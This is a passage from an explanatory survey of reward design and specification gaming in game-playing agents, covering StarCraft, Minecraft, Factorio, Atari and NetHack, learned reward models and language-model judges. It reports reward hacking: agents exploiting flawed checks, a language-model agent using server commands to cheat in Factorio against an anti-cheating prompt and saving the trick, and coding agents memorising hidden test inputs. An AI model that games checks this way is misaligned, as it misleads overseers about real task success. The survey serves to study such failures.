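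In Pan and colleagues' 2022 experiments, rewards that measured the wrong thing caused more trouble than rewards that gave the right thing the wrong weight, which is close to what Jsevillamol had suggested. The level-25 bug is closer to a wrong weight, because the agent still earned reward for experience and for winning. OpenAI Five is therefore a good example of a reward that still worked despite one large error, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a reward built mainly on the wrong measure.

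### StarCraft II agents before AlphaStar

In early experiments described in *StarCraft II* (2017), DeepMind trained agents against the game's easiest built-in computer opponent. A win earned 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and a game that lasted 30 minutes counted as a tie. None of the agents learned to win. The most successful one played as the Terrans, who can lift their buildings off the ground. It avoided constant defeat by moving its buildings out of the enemy's reach, because a player loses only when all their buildings are gone.

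Under this reward, an agent does better by hiding than by fighting until it can win half its games. Fighting and winning with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, while hiding for a tie earns 0. But an agent that hides gets little practice at winning, so even a reward based only on the result can keep it from learning to win.

Other agents in the same experiments learned from the score that the game itself calculates. Most of them kept their first workers mining and built nothing else. They would have scored higher by building more workers to collect more resources. In a smaller task that rewarded only the resources collected, the best agent averaged 3,978 and a top human player 7,566. The agents that only mined were therefore following a poor proxy and also failing to learn how to score well on it.

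*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes a clearer case in which pursuing score conflicted with winning. Against a weak computer opponent, an agent trained on the score sometimes ignored chances to attack the enemy base and missed its best opportunity to win. The study also compared a win–loss reward with a hand-made one. Both worked well against easy opponents, but the win–loss reward did relatively poorly against a harder one. A new agent is more likely to beat a weak opponent by chance, which gives it more wins to learn from.

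### AlphaStar's rewards for following human strategies

AlphaStar also earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain that they left this reward undiscounted so that it would accurately reflect the goal of winning. They avoided the earlier agents' failure by first training AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

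Reinforcement learning could still have led this agent to forget most of what it had copied. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will steer it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well. Finding a good air strategy by chance would take thousands of correct steps in a row.

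To keep such strategies in play, the team gave AlphaStar additional rewards for following a plan taken from a human game. One reward compared the first 20 units and buildings the agent made with those in the human game, using the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. Another compared which units, buildings and upgrades had appeared at any point in the game, and counted the differences.

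An agent could in principle copy a plan perfectly and fail to win, but several features of AlphaStar's design reduced this risk. Each type of additional reward was active only 25 per cent of the time, while the result of the match always counted. The plans came from many different games, so the agent couldn't settle on one that was easy to copy. When AlphaStar played people online, it had no plan to follow and chose its own strategy.

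AlphaStar also received a penalty whenever its choice of actions differed from that of the agent trained only to imitate people. The penalty was mainly meant to keep AlphaStar exploring sensible ways to play. Laidlaw and colleagues later used a similar penalty to prevent reward hacking.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts on a simplified version of the project with one map and one of the game's three races. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

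| Training method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on results | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans as well | 1,540 |

After the agent had learned by imitation, reinforcement learning on match results alone added only 84 points. The penalty added another 380. Rewards for following plans added a further 140, enough to win about 69 per cent of games against the version without them. Imitation and the penalty contributed much more than these rewards.

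The agent with no human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which was rated 418. In Dota 2, by contrast, an agent trained only on wins beat a rule-based bot. One likely reason is that Dota 2 moves towards a result even when the players do little, because creeps keep marching on both bases. In StarCraft II, two beginners may never build an army, and most of their games could end without a winner. The two experiments also differed in amount of training and much else, so comparing them can't establish the reason.

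OpenAI and DeepMind both used a great deal of human knowledge. OpenAI's team wrote what it knew into the rewards and used fixed scripts to decide which items the heroes bought, while DeepMind took the equivalent knowledge from recorded games. With recordings, the designer does not have to put a value on each tower or unit of gold, but this approach is possible only for games that many people have already played and recorded.

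In October 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* reported that the agent's final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Later projects did not settle on AlphaStar's approach. Sony still wrote progress rewards and collision penalties by hand for the racing agent it presented in 2022, and the team whose agent finished Pokémon Red in 2025 used even more kinds of hand-written reward. Researchers have also tried to automate part of reward design. Vinyals and colleagues describe related work on capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III, in which the added rewards evolved across a population of competing agents. More recently, Ma and colleagues had a language model write the rewards for Gran Turismo.

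## Milestones, production totals and factory size as rewards in building games

Dota 2 and StarCraft II matches end with a winner, so OpenAI and DeepMind could check their agents against the result. Minecraft can be played indefinitely, and Factorio players usually aim to keep expanding their factory, so anyone training an agent on these games has to decide what counts as doing well. One option is to list milestones and reward each one once, or up to a cap, as the Pokémon Red designers did with story events. The other is to reward a running total, such as the value of everything a factory has made, which can grow without limit.

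### OpenAI's item rewards in Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI agent that had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe in a new Minecraft world. To make one, a player has to chop wood, craft tools, dig up stone and iron, smelt the iron in a furnace, and find diamonds deep underground. The agent used a mouse and keyboard and chose 20 actions per second. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacks at random half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of succeeding on a given try.

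To set the rewards, the team worked backwards from the pickaxe and listed what a person would gather on the way.

| Tier | Items, with the number rewarded | Points for the full number of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 11 cobblestones, and one each of crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe and furnace | 1 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 |
| Iron | 3 ore, 3 ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 |
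| Diamond | diamonds and diamond pickaxes, both without limit | 8 for three diamonds, 8 for each pickaxe |

Within each tier, the team divided the points by the number of items, so twenty planks earn as much as one crafting table. If every plank had earned a full point, the agent might have concentrated on planks and neglected the table. An agent that collects everything below diamond earns 24 points, and three diamonds and a pickaxe bring the total to 40. The team left the diamond rewards uncapped so that the agent would continue after making its first pickaxe.

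With the same rewards, the results depended almost entirely on what the agent had learned beforehand.

| Starting point | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Random network | Occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves; never collected logs reliably |
| "Foundation model" that imitated 70,000 hours of online video | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but not smelting |
| "Early-game model", which also imitated videos of people starting new worlds | The whole sequence |
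| Early-game model, without a penalty for departing from its original behaviour | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. The figures for human players with the same goal were 57, 15 and 12 per cent. People who found diamonds usually made the diamond pickaxe, while the agent did so about one time in eight. The agent may have run out of time or found fewer than the three diamonds it needed.

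The penalty in the last row resembles the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play. Baker and colleagues think that without it, the agent forgot how to do later steps while it was still learning the first ones. Discounting may be another reason imitation mattered so much. People often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. At the agent's discount factor of γ = 0.999, a reward 10,000 actions away is worth about 1/22,000 of its full value. The diamond reward therefore gave an agent with a new iron pickaxe almost no incentive to start looking, and the agent probably relied mostly on habits copied from people.

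Some of the rewards conflicted. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table, which the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe. The successful agent learned to go back for objects such as crafting tables. The team also rewarded torches because they light up caves and keep enemies away, but the agent rarely placed them. Torches could earn at most 2 points, which limited how much this reward could distort the agent's play.

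Dharna and colleagues report that an agent that started from OpenAI's foundation model exploited a glitch to trigger the crafting-table reward without getting a table it could use. The behaviour did not appear when training started from the early-game model. The reward was only one point, and an agent needs a usable table to make any of the pickaxes, so the glitch was of little benefit to an agent capable of going further.

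The agent did not always go for the larger reward either. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), researchers gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The diamond was worth about 20 times as much as the tree, but the agent chose the tree in the first of two trials and the diamond in the second. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, though chopping the tree matches what the agent usually does at the start of a game.

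OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the tiers or the caps. Some preliminary runs gave every item the same total reward, but they also used a different learning rate and a stronger penalty for departing from the original behaviour.

### Diamonds without human play, and without playing

DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It received rewards for milestones on the way to a diamond and had no human recordings to imitate. The agent learns a "world model", a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and uses it to improve its policy. The same settings worked on more than 150 other tasks, so its success did not depend on tuning for Minecraft.

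Milestone rewards were enough for DreamerV3 to discover the full sequence in the diamond task, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that the agent solves the task only occasionally, and suggests that a lack of long-term memory may be the cause.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from a fixed set of recordings and never practised in the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) explains that the researchers marked where each milestone occurred in OpenAI's recordings and attached a reward to it. The agent reached a diamond in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long test episodes. OpenAI's agent did much better in ten minutes, but it had practised for about 1.4 million episodes.

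### Machines without a factory

*Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) applies milestone rewards to a simplified imitation of Factorio. In its Easy Rocket task, the agent has 2,000 steps to build a rocket from 100 hulls and 100 engine units. Making that many parts by hand would take too long, so the agent needs a production line. It earns 1 point for each of 25 achievements.

Ten agents trained for 10 billion steps each with Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm also used to train the Pokémon Red agents. Their average return levelled off at 17.7 points after about 1.5 billion steps. They learned to gather ore, craft machines and place them on the map, but none built even a partly working factory. The task is possible, since a hand-written script earned all 25 points on each of 16 maps.

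Of the 25 achievements, three are for holding ore, 15 for having certain numbers of machines on the map, and three for miners that are digging. An agent can earn all 21 of these points without connecting any two machines. The last four are for producing a hull, an engine unit and a rocket, and for placing the rocket. A score of 17.7 out of 25 may therefore reflect very little progress towards a factory.

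This is not clearly specification gaming, because an agent that built the rocket would earn more. Beurskens and colleagues attribute the failure to exploration, since the agents rarely came across the harder steps by chance. They write, for example, that the agents had no incentive to collect copper, which engine units require. But they also rewarded agents for holding one of every ore and for placing mechanical arms, which also need copper, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

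Discounting may have contributed. All ten runs used γ = 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counted for about 0.7 per cent of its full value. An agent that could earn a point now by placing another conveyor belt had little incentive to build a production line that would pay off much later.

This should be fairly easy to test. A billion steps of training take about eight minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, so an agent reaches the plateau in roughly 12 minutes. Twenty runs of each of two reward designs would take about eight hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to train one Pokémon Red agent in the ablation study.

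### How Factorio's production score works

In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) used the full game and measured success by a total with no upper limit. They tested language models, which received a written goal and played by writing short Python programs. Nobody trained these models on the score, so their play is not evidence of what an agent would do after training to maximise it over millions of games.

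The score starts from fixed prices for raw materials, such as 3.1 for iron ore, 3.6 for copper ore and 3.0 for coal. The price of anything else comes from its recipe. If the n ingredients cost C in total and the recipe needs an amount of energy e, the price is

V = 1.025ⁿ⁻² × C + ln(e + 1) × √C.

If there are several recipes, the cheapest sets the price. The production score then adds up, over all items,

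V × (number produced − number consumed).

Subtracting consumption prevents double counting. When a machine turns iron plates into a gear, the score adds the price of the gear and subtracts the price of the plates. For a recipe with two ingredients, the difference is ln(e + 1) × √C, which is always positive, so the score rises every time the factory makes such an item.

Whether the formula favours simple or complicated products depends on what is scarce. With e = 1, assembling 4 points' worth of ingredients adds about 1.4 points, and assembling 400 points' worth adds about 14. If machine time is the limit and both items take equally long to make, the high-value item earns more. If raw materials are the limit, 400 points' worth of ingredients would add about 139 points when made into 100 low-value items, ten times as much as when made into one high-value item. This comparison covers only the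 final stage of assembly, and a high-value item usually needs several stages, each of which adds its own margin.

### How the total can part from a useful factory

The score treats a product in a chest as an asset, whether or not anyone will ever use it. Suppose ten drills each dig 30 iron ore a minute and drop it into chests. Ignoring the cost of power, they earn

10 × 30 × 3.1 = 930 points a minute,

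or 55,800 points in an hour. All the agent has built is a large pile of ore.

Suppose the factory turns its ore into science packs, which laboratories use up to research new technology. If the game counts this use as consumption, the score rises by each pack's price when the factory makes it and falls by the same amount when a laboratory uses it. The ore and other ingredients cancel out in the same way, so the whole chain adds nothing directly to the score. Research raises the score only if the technology increases production later.

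A trained agent might not wait for that. Imagine research that uses up packs worth 5,000 points and, 100 steps later, starts to raise production by 100 points a step. The higher output repays the cost after another 50 steps. At γ = 0.99, however, the present value of the gain is only

0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 3,660 points.

The agent would therefore do better to keep the packs in a chest.

A badly chosen price can also lead an agent to mass-produce the wrong item. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine can make either 12 circuits a minute, each adding 20 points, or 60 pipes a minute, each from a plate worth 5 points. At a price of 6 points per pipe, pipes earn 60 points a minute and circuits earn 240. If someone sets the pipe price at 12 by mistake, pipes earn 420, and the highest-scoring policy is to fill the map with pipe machines. Factorio's formula makes a mistake of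 this size less likely because it calculates prices from ingredients, but those prices do not fall as supply grows.

OpenAI's Minecraft reward avoided this problem for most items by capping how many of each earned a reward. The agent earned nothing for cobblestone after the eleventh piece, for example. A similar cap in Factorio would stop rewarding production that a large factory needs, since it uses thousands of plates. A designer could instead reward only useful finished goods, but a new agent would then have much less to learn from.

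No published report describes a trained agent hoarding unused output or mass-producing an overpriced item in Factorio. These examples are inferred from what the score rewards. One reason for the lack of evidence is that the game normally runs at 60 ticks a second, so a single copy would take more than five years to run 10 billion steps, the length of one Factoriax run. The closest documented case is probably the early StarCraft II agents that trained on the game's score and did little except keep their first workers mining.

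*Lux S2* describes a project that trained agents with production rewards in Lux AI Season 2, a programming competition in which two players run factories and robots. The factories turn ice into water, which keeps them going, and ore into metal, which they use to build robots. According to the change log, the project's author doubled the reward for metal and ore and halved the reward for water and ice, making ore four times as valuable relative to ice as before.

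The author does not report how this affected the agents' play. An agent that put too much effort into ore might let its factories run out of water, but the log doesn't show whether that happened. According to earlier entries, the author stopped rewarding power generation and began rewarding robot building, then added rewards for keeping factories and robots alive. These changes shift the reward from producing a resource towards what the agent builds and keeps alive. The author doesn't explain them in the log, and changed so much else between runs that the graphs of training progress can't show the effect of any one reward on its own.

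### What language models did in Factorio

Hopkins and colleagues tested six models in two settings. In open play, each model started on a new map with the instruction to "build the largest factory possible" and could submit up to 5,000 programs. In lab play, a set of bounded tasks, the model received all the machines and technology it needed and had to build a production line for one item. To pass, the line had to make 16 items, or 250 units of a fluid, in a minute without the model's intervention. The first version of the paper has 24 of these tasks, and the published version lists 33.

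The best model in open play, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median score of 293,206. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, scored 54,998, slightly less than the ten drills in the example would earn in an hour. The researchers also counted milestones, such as making an item for the first time, and the two models were almost level, with 28 and 26. The score separated the models much more clearly because it measured how much they produced, while milestones showed how much of the game they had reached.

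Claude was the only model that consistently invested in research. About 3,000 steps in, it began using electric drills, after which its score rose from around 200,000 to 300,000. Research can therefore gain more points than it gives up, at least for a model that doesn't discount future points. Other models pursued less useful goals. Gemini 2 made more than 300 wooden chests by hand in 100 steps. The researchers attribute this to short-sighted planning, and there is no sign that the model was mass-producing an easy item for points.

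Lab play was difficult for all six models. Claude again did best, passing 21.9 per cent of attempts and completing 7 of the 24 tasks. The models often placed machines so close together that there was no room to connect them.

The project's website, *Factorio Learning Environment*, reports results from rerunning lab play with the strongest models of September 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. For the first time, models passed some of the tasks in the harder half. Many did so by carrying materials by hand and storing them in chests, which let them meet the target without building a fully automatic factory.

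The one-minute test was meant to prevent this, but the plates in a chest can easily last longer than that. A gear takes two iron plates, so a chest of 32 plates is enough for the 16 gears the task requires, even if no drill or furnace is running. A ten-minute test at the same rate would need 320 plates. The website suggests raising the production target instead, until manual supply becomes impractical. A fixed target with no reward for exceeding it removes the incentive to overproduce, but the agent can still meet it with production it could not sustain.

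*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest Factorio results. Its software lets a language model save notes, write reusable programs and delegate work to copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 5 used it to research 24 of the game's 196 technologies in seven days, and was 71 per cent of the way through another. It once reset the world by mistake and fell from five technologies to one, but recovered. Its progress showed no sign of stalling when the run ended. Technologies are milestones, so this result isn't directly comparable with the production scores from 2025.

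In a separate run, the agent found that it could use commands to the game server to put resources directly into its assembly machines. It did so despite a timed prompt intended to prevent cheating, then saved the trick as a skill for later use. Hopkins and colleagues had seen no direct reward hacking in their tests, but warned that they had put little optimisation pressure on the models and that agents might exploit either the programming interface or the game itself. The later case shows that a language model can find such an exploit without any training on the score. Unlike hoarding ore in chests, this exploit broke the rules of the game.

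Longer tasks may give agents more opportunities to game their rewards, but the best measurements come from programming, not games. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and the study measured reward hacking as the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. The gap that marked the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the gap also includes honest failures to make a large program work. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.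 Agents could exploit a long game in a similar way when its reward checks parts of a factory separately, as in Factoriax, but nobody has measured whether gaming increases with the length of a game.

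## Experiments with rewards learned from people or language models

The designers of the Minecraft and Factorio rewards decided in advance what each item was worth. A designer can instead show a judge, either a person or a language model, two short pieces of play and ask which is better. After thousands of comparisons, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict the judge's answers, and the agent trains with the model's output as its reward. Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback as a remedy for the CoastRunners boat's behaviour, but a reward model is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit its mistakes.

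### Turning comparisons into a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The judge could pick one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The reward model gives every step of a clip a number. If these numbers add up to R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives the probability that the judge prefers A:

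P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. With a lead of 3 points, the figure is 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. Elo ratings, like those DeepMind used for AlphaStar, convert a difference in rating into a probability of winning in a similar way.

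The agent plays and learns from the current reward model while people compare clips of its latest play and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. These people therefore see new behaviour soon after the agent learns it.

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that a judge comparing a 10-point clip with a better one gives the same answer whether the better clip is worth 11 points or 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data also includes comparisons with clips that score in between.

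### Human judges and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven Atari games. At three to five seconds per comparison, that took about five hours of work per game. The agents never received the game's score, which served only to measure how well they played.

In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human comparisons beat one trained on the score with a similar algorithm. An untrained agent rarely passes another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so their comparisons acted as a shaping reward without anyone having to write one. In most of the other games, human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of comparisons made by a program that preferred the higher-scoring clip. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons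 never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result from human comparisons comes from a single run.

Christiano and colleagues also taught an agent to drive level with other cars in Enduro, using about 1,300 comparisons. The game's score would have been useless for this because it rewards overtaking.

Ibarz and colleagues extended the method to nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons each. Their agents began by imitating recordings of an expert player, which helped greatly in games where random play earns almost nothing. The table shows average scores for agents that learned from comparisons and for agents that learned from the game's score. A program made these comparisons according to the score and also automatically preferred some of the expert's clips to the agent's.

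| Game | Trained on comparisons | Trained on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better in two games and much worse in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that must surface for air. The agent never learned to surface. Running out of air carried only a small penalty, and the agent could spend the time it saved shooting enemies. The comparisons also did not capture how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting. However, the agents trained on comparisons received far less feedback, because the comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of their play.

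### Reward models that stopped learning

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model was already trained. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's output rose steeply during training while the game score fell sharply.

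These reward models had worked well for the agents they were trained alongside. A reward model is accurate mainly for the kinds of play it was trained on, and a new agent can reach situations that no judge ever compared. If the model overrates one of them, training steers the agent towards it. When the model is updated regularly, clips of the exploit soon appear in the comparisons, and the judge marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily in runs with updates, but found persistent exploits only when the reward model was frozen.

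Updating the learned reward cannot correct for a judge who consistently prefers the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, people favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. A hand-written death penalty can have the same effect. The judges also made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

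### Why NetHack's score is a poor guide to finishing the game

An agent can raise its score in NetHack by playing in ways that make little sense for winning. To win, a player has to build a character strong enough to survive the whole dungeon, but the score rewards depth, kills and gold from the start. Many high scorers in the 2021 competition stayed on the early levels. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained an agent on the score and found that it did the opposite. It hurried down the stairs for the points and the gold on each new level, and met dangerous monsters before it had enough experience to fight them.

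Depth is an unreliable measure of progress. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* notes that players revisit earlier levels and enter side branches such as the Gnomish Mines. The journey out with the amulet reaches no new depth.

The score also gives the agent a reason to kill its pet, a kitten or little dog that starts the game with the player and helps in fights. Killing the pet earns points, and a dead pet can't take kills that would have earned the agent more points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 per cent of games.

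### How Motif turned game messages into a reward

Motif replaces the human judge with a language model. NetHack displays a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from agents at different stages of training and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 compare 500,000 pairs. For each pair, the model first wrote a summary of NetHack, then discussed the two messages, and finally chose one or neither. They then trained a small reward model on these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula.

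The agent did not receive the reward model's output unchanged. Messages rated below the median earned nothing. The rest earned

r / N³,

where r is the message's rating and N is the number of times it has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the first and the third a twenty-seventh. Even if the agent repeated a message for ever, the total would be only about 1.2 times what it earned the first time, so farming one message is nearly worthless. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division by N³, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama favoured messages about armour and weapons, but the agent had no action that would let it use them.

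An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Llama's choices reward steps that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door, before anything valuable has happened. The agent trained on Llama's choices alone also lived longer, killed more monsters and killed its pet in only 33.4 per cent of games, though that figure varied widely between runs. On tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents with the learned reward made progress, while agents with only the task's reward, or with a standard exploration bonus, never succeeded.

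The gain in score is less surprising because the prompt told Llama to favour a high score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs, so the old proxy was still part of the judge's instructions. Without these hints, Llama's choices still produced a useful reward, but the agent's score was clearly lower. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses a NetHack prompt with the same advice.

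Changing the prompt changed how the agent played. When Llama was asked to prefer collecting gold, the agent collected 106 per cent more of it than with a prompt that gave no hints. Asking Llama to prefer combat raised kills by 150 per cent. That instruction also raised the rating of the message for confirming an attack on the little dog, because it made no exception for pets.

### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

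In one NetHack task, the agent earns 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With Motif's reward added, agents succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level.

The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating NetHack player sees monsters as other creatures. The agent then approached a monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The program that judged success checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a win.

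Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. The task's reward gave the agent an incentive to trigger the check, but an agent trained only on that reward never learned the trick. With Motif's reward, the agent also learned to survive and fight well enough to carry it out. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". After weighting, success earned 50 × 10 = 500 points, while a message rated one standard deviation above average earned 0.1 on its first appearance, so hallucinating the Oracle once was worth 5,000 such messages before discounting.

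The fault was in the hand-written check, not the reward model. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check to reject hallucinating agents, some agents found the real Oracle, though less often than agents under the original check had hallucinated it. They also found that, even with the original check, a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. A designer could hardly have predicted the difference from reading the two prompts. Dharna and colleagues list the case among those where modern language models make old kinds of failure worse.

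The success rate alone would not have shown the problem, because the same check determined both the reward and whether an attempt counted as a success.

### Reward models that keep learning, and one that judges pictures

Klissarov and colleagues froze Motif's reward model before training the agent, but they did not report the kind of collapse seen in Atari. One likely reason is that NetHack's messages use a limited set of phrases, so an agent is less likely to find an input that was missing from the reward model's training data. Dividing by N³ also means that any single overrated message adds little reward.

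Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, updated the reward during training instead. Their system, ONI, sends new messages from the agent's own games to a smaller Llama model, which labels each one helpful or unhelpful. The model labelled about 810,000 messages over 2 billion steps. The best version of ONI matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, and it didn't need the extra billion steps of play that Motif used to collect messages before training. Zheng and colleagues kept the original Oracle task although they knew about the hallucination trick, so success on that task doesn't show that an agent went near the Oracle.

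They also tested a less compute-intensive reward that compares the words in a message with the words in a written goal. One agent's goal was to collect gold without killing monsters, and another's was to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two behaved almost identically, presumably because the goals contain nearly the same words. Agents trained with Llama's labels did what their goals described.

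*MaestroMotif* (2024), a successor to Motif, trains separate NetHack skills, each with its own reward. In early experiments, the game's messages alone gave the language model too little context to tell which behaviour suited which skill.

In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 compare pictures from small tasks built from NetHack and choose the more interesting one. In one task, the agent had to find a key and open a chest. An agent trained only on the reward learned from these choices often brought the key to the chest and then hovered beside it, because this earned a high reward at every step, while opening the chest ended the episode. Hand-written rewards that are given at every step for a total have the same flaw. For example, if the reward were 1 per step and γ = 0.99, waiting forever would give a discounted return of 100, so opening the chest would have to earn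 more than that.

Sancaktar and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for situations whose outcome the agent could not yet predict. The bonus encouraged the agent to try something new once it reached an interesting place, and the agent opened the chest more often.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as a program. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this for Minecraft with three components, all based on language models. The first writes the reward code, the second reviews it, and the third analyzes the agent's failures and suggests changes. When an agent looking for diamonds kept dying in lava, the third component proposed a penalty for touching lava. The first added it to the code, and the retrained agent learned to turn away. Whidden went through the same cycle by hand with Pokémon Red.

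Checking that such code runs is much easier than checking that it rewards the right thing. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), which deals with control problems rather than games, uses automatic tests to confirm that each candidate program runs and returns a result of the right type. The soccer robot's reward for touching the ball would have passed those tests even though it rewarded the wrong thing.

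*Octax* (2025) describes a test on short arcade games in which a small OpenAI model was given a game's machine code and had to identify which of 16 memory registers held the score. Unlike Murphy's 2013 program, the model had to justify its choice from the code. Even a correct answer only recovers the game's own score, which may be a flawed proxy.

Generated rewards are also not covered by the 1999 theorem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards do not generally have the potential-based form the theorem requires, and offers diagnostic checks to catch faulty ones during revision.

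Code has a clear advantage over a reward model because a designer can read it and spot a missing deduction. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the language model needs the game's source code or a detailed description of its variables, and that a short program can't easily judge free text such as NetHack's messages.

### How much the judge can see

Ibarz and colleagues' results support the claim that learned rewards can prevent agents from gaming the reward, as long as someone keeps checking the agent's latest behaviour. The fall in pet killing from 99.4 to 33.4 per cent also shows that a learned reward can discourage behaviour that the game's score encouraged. But the other experiments did not remove the fault. It moved to the judges' preferences in Breakout and to the reward model when the Atari reward models were frozen, and it stayed in a line of hand-written code in the Oracle task.

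Long games make judging harder because the evidence of a bad habit may be spread over hours. A two-second clip of Bulbasaur regaining health in Pokémon Red looks like good play, whether it is the first time or the 399th. Longer clips would help, but they take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and chose the shortest clips that people could follow easily.

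Human effort grows with the length of training too. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, the 6,800 comparisons for a run of 50 million steps take about nine hours. The same number of comparisons per step would take about 360 hours over the 2 billion steps of a NetHack run. This is a strong reason to use a language model as the judge, and Yang and colleagues describe replacing human judges in the same way when training language models. Frequent updates then correct the reward model when it departs from the language model's judgements, but if the language model overrates some kind of play, every new batch of labels will repeat the mistake.
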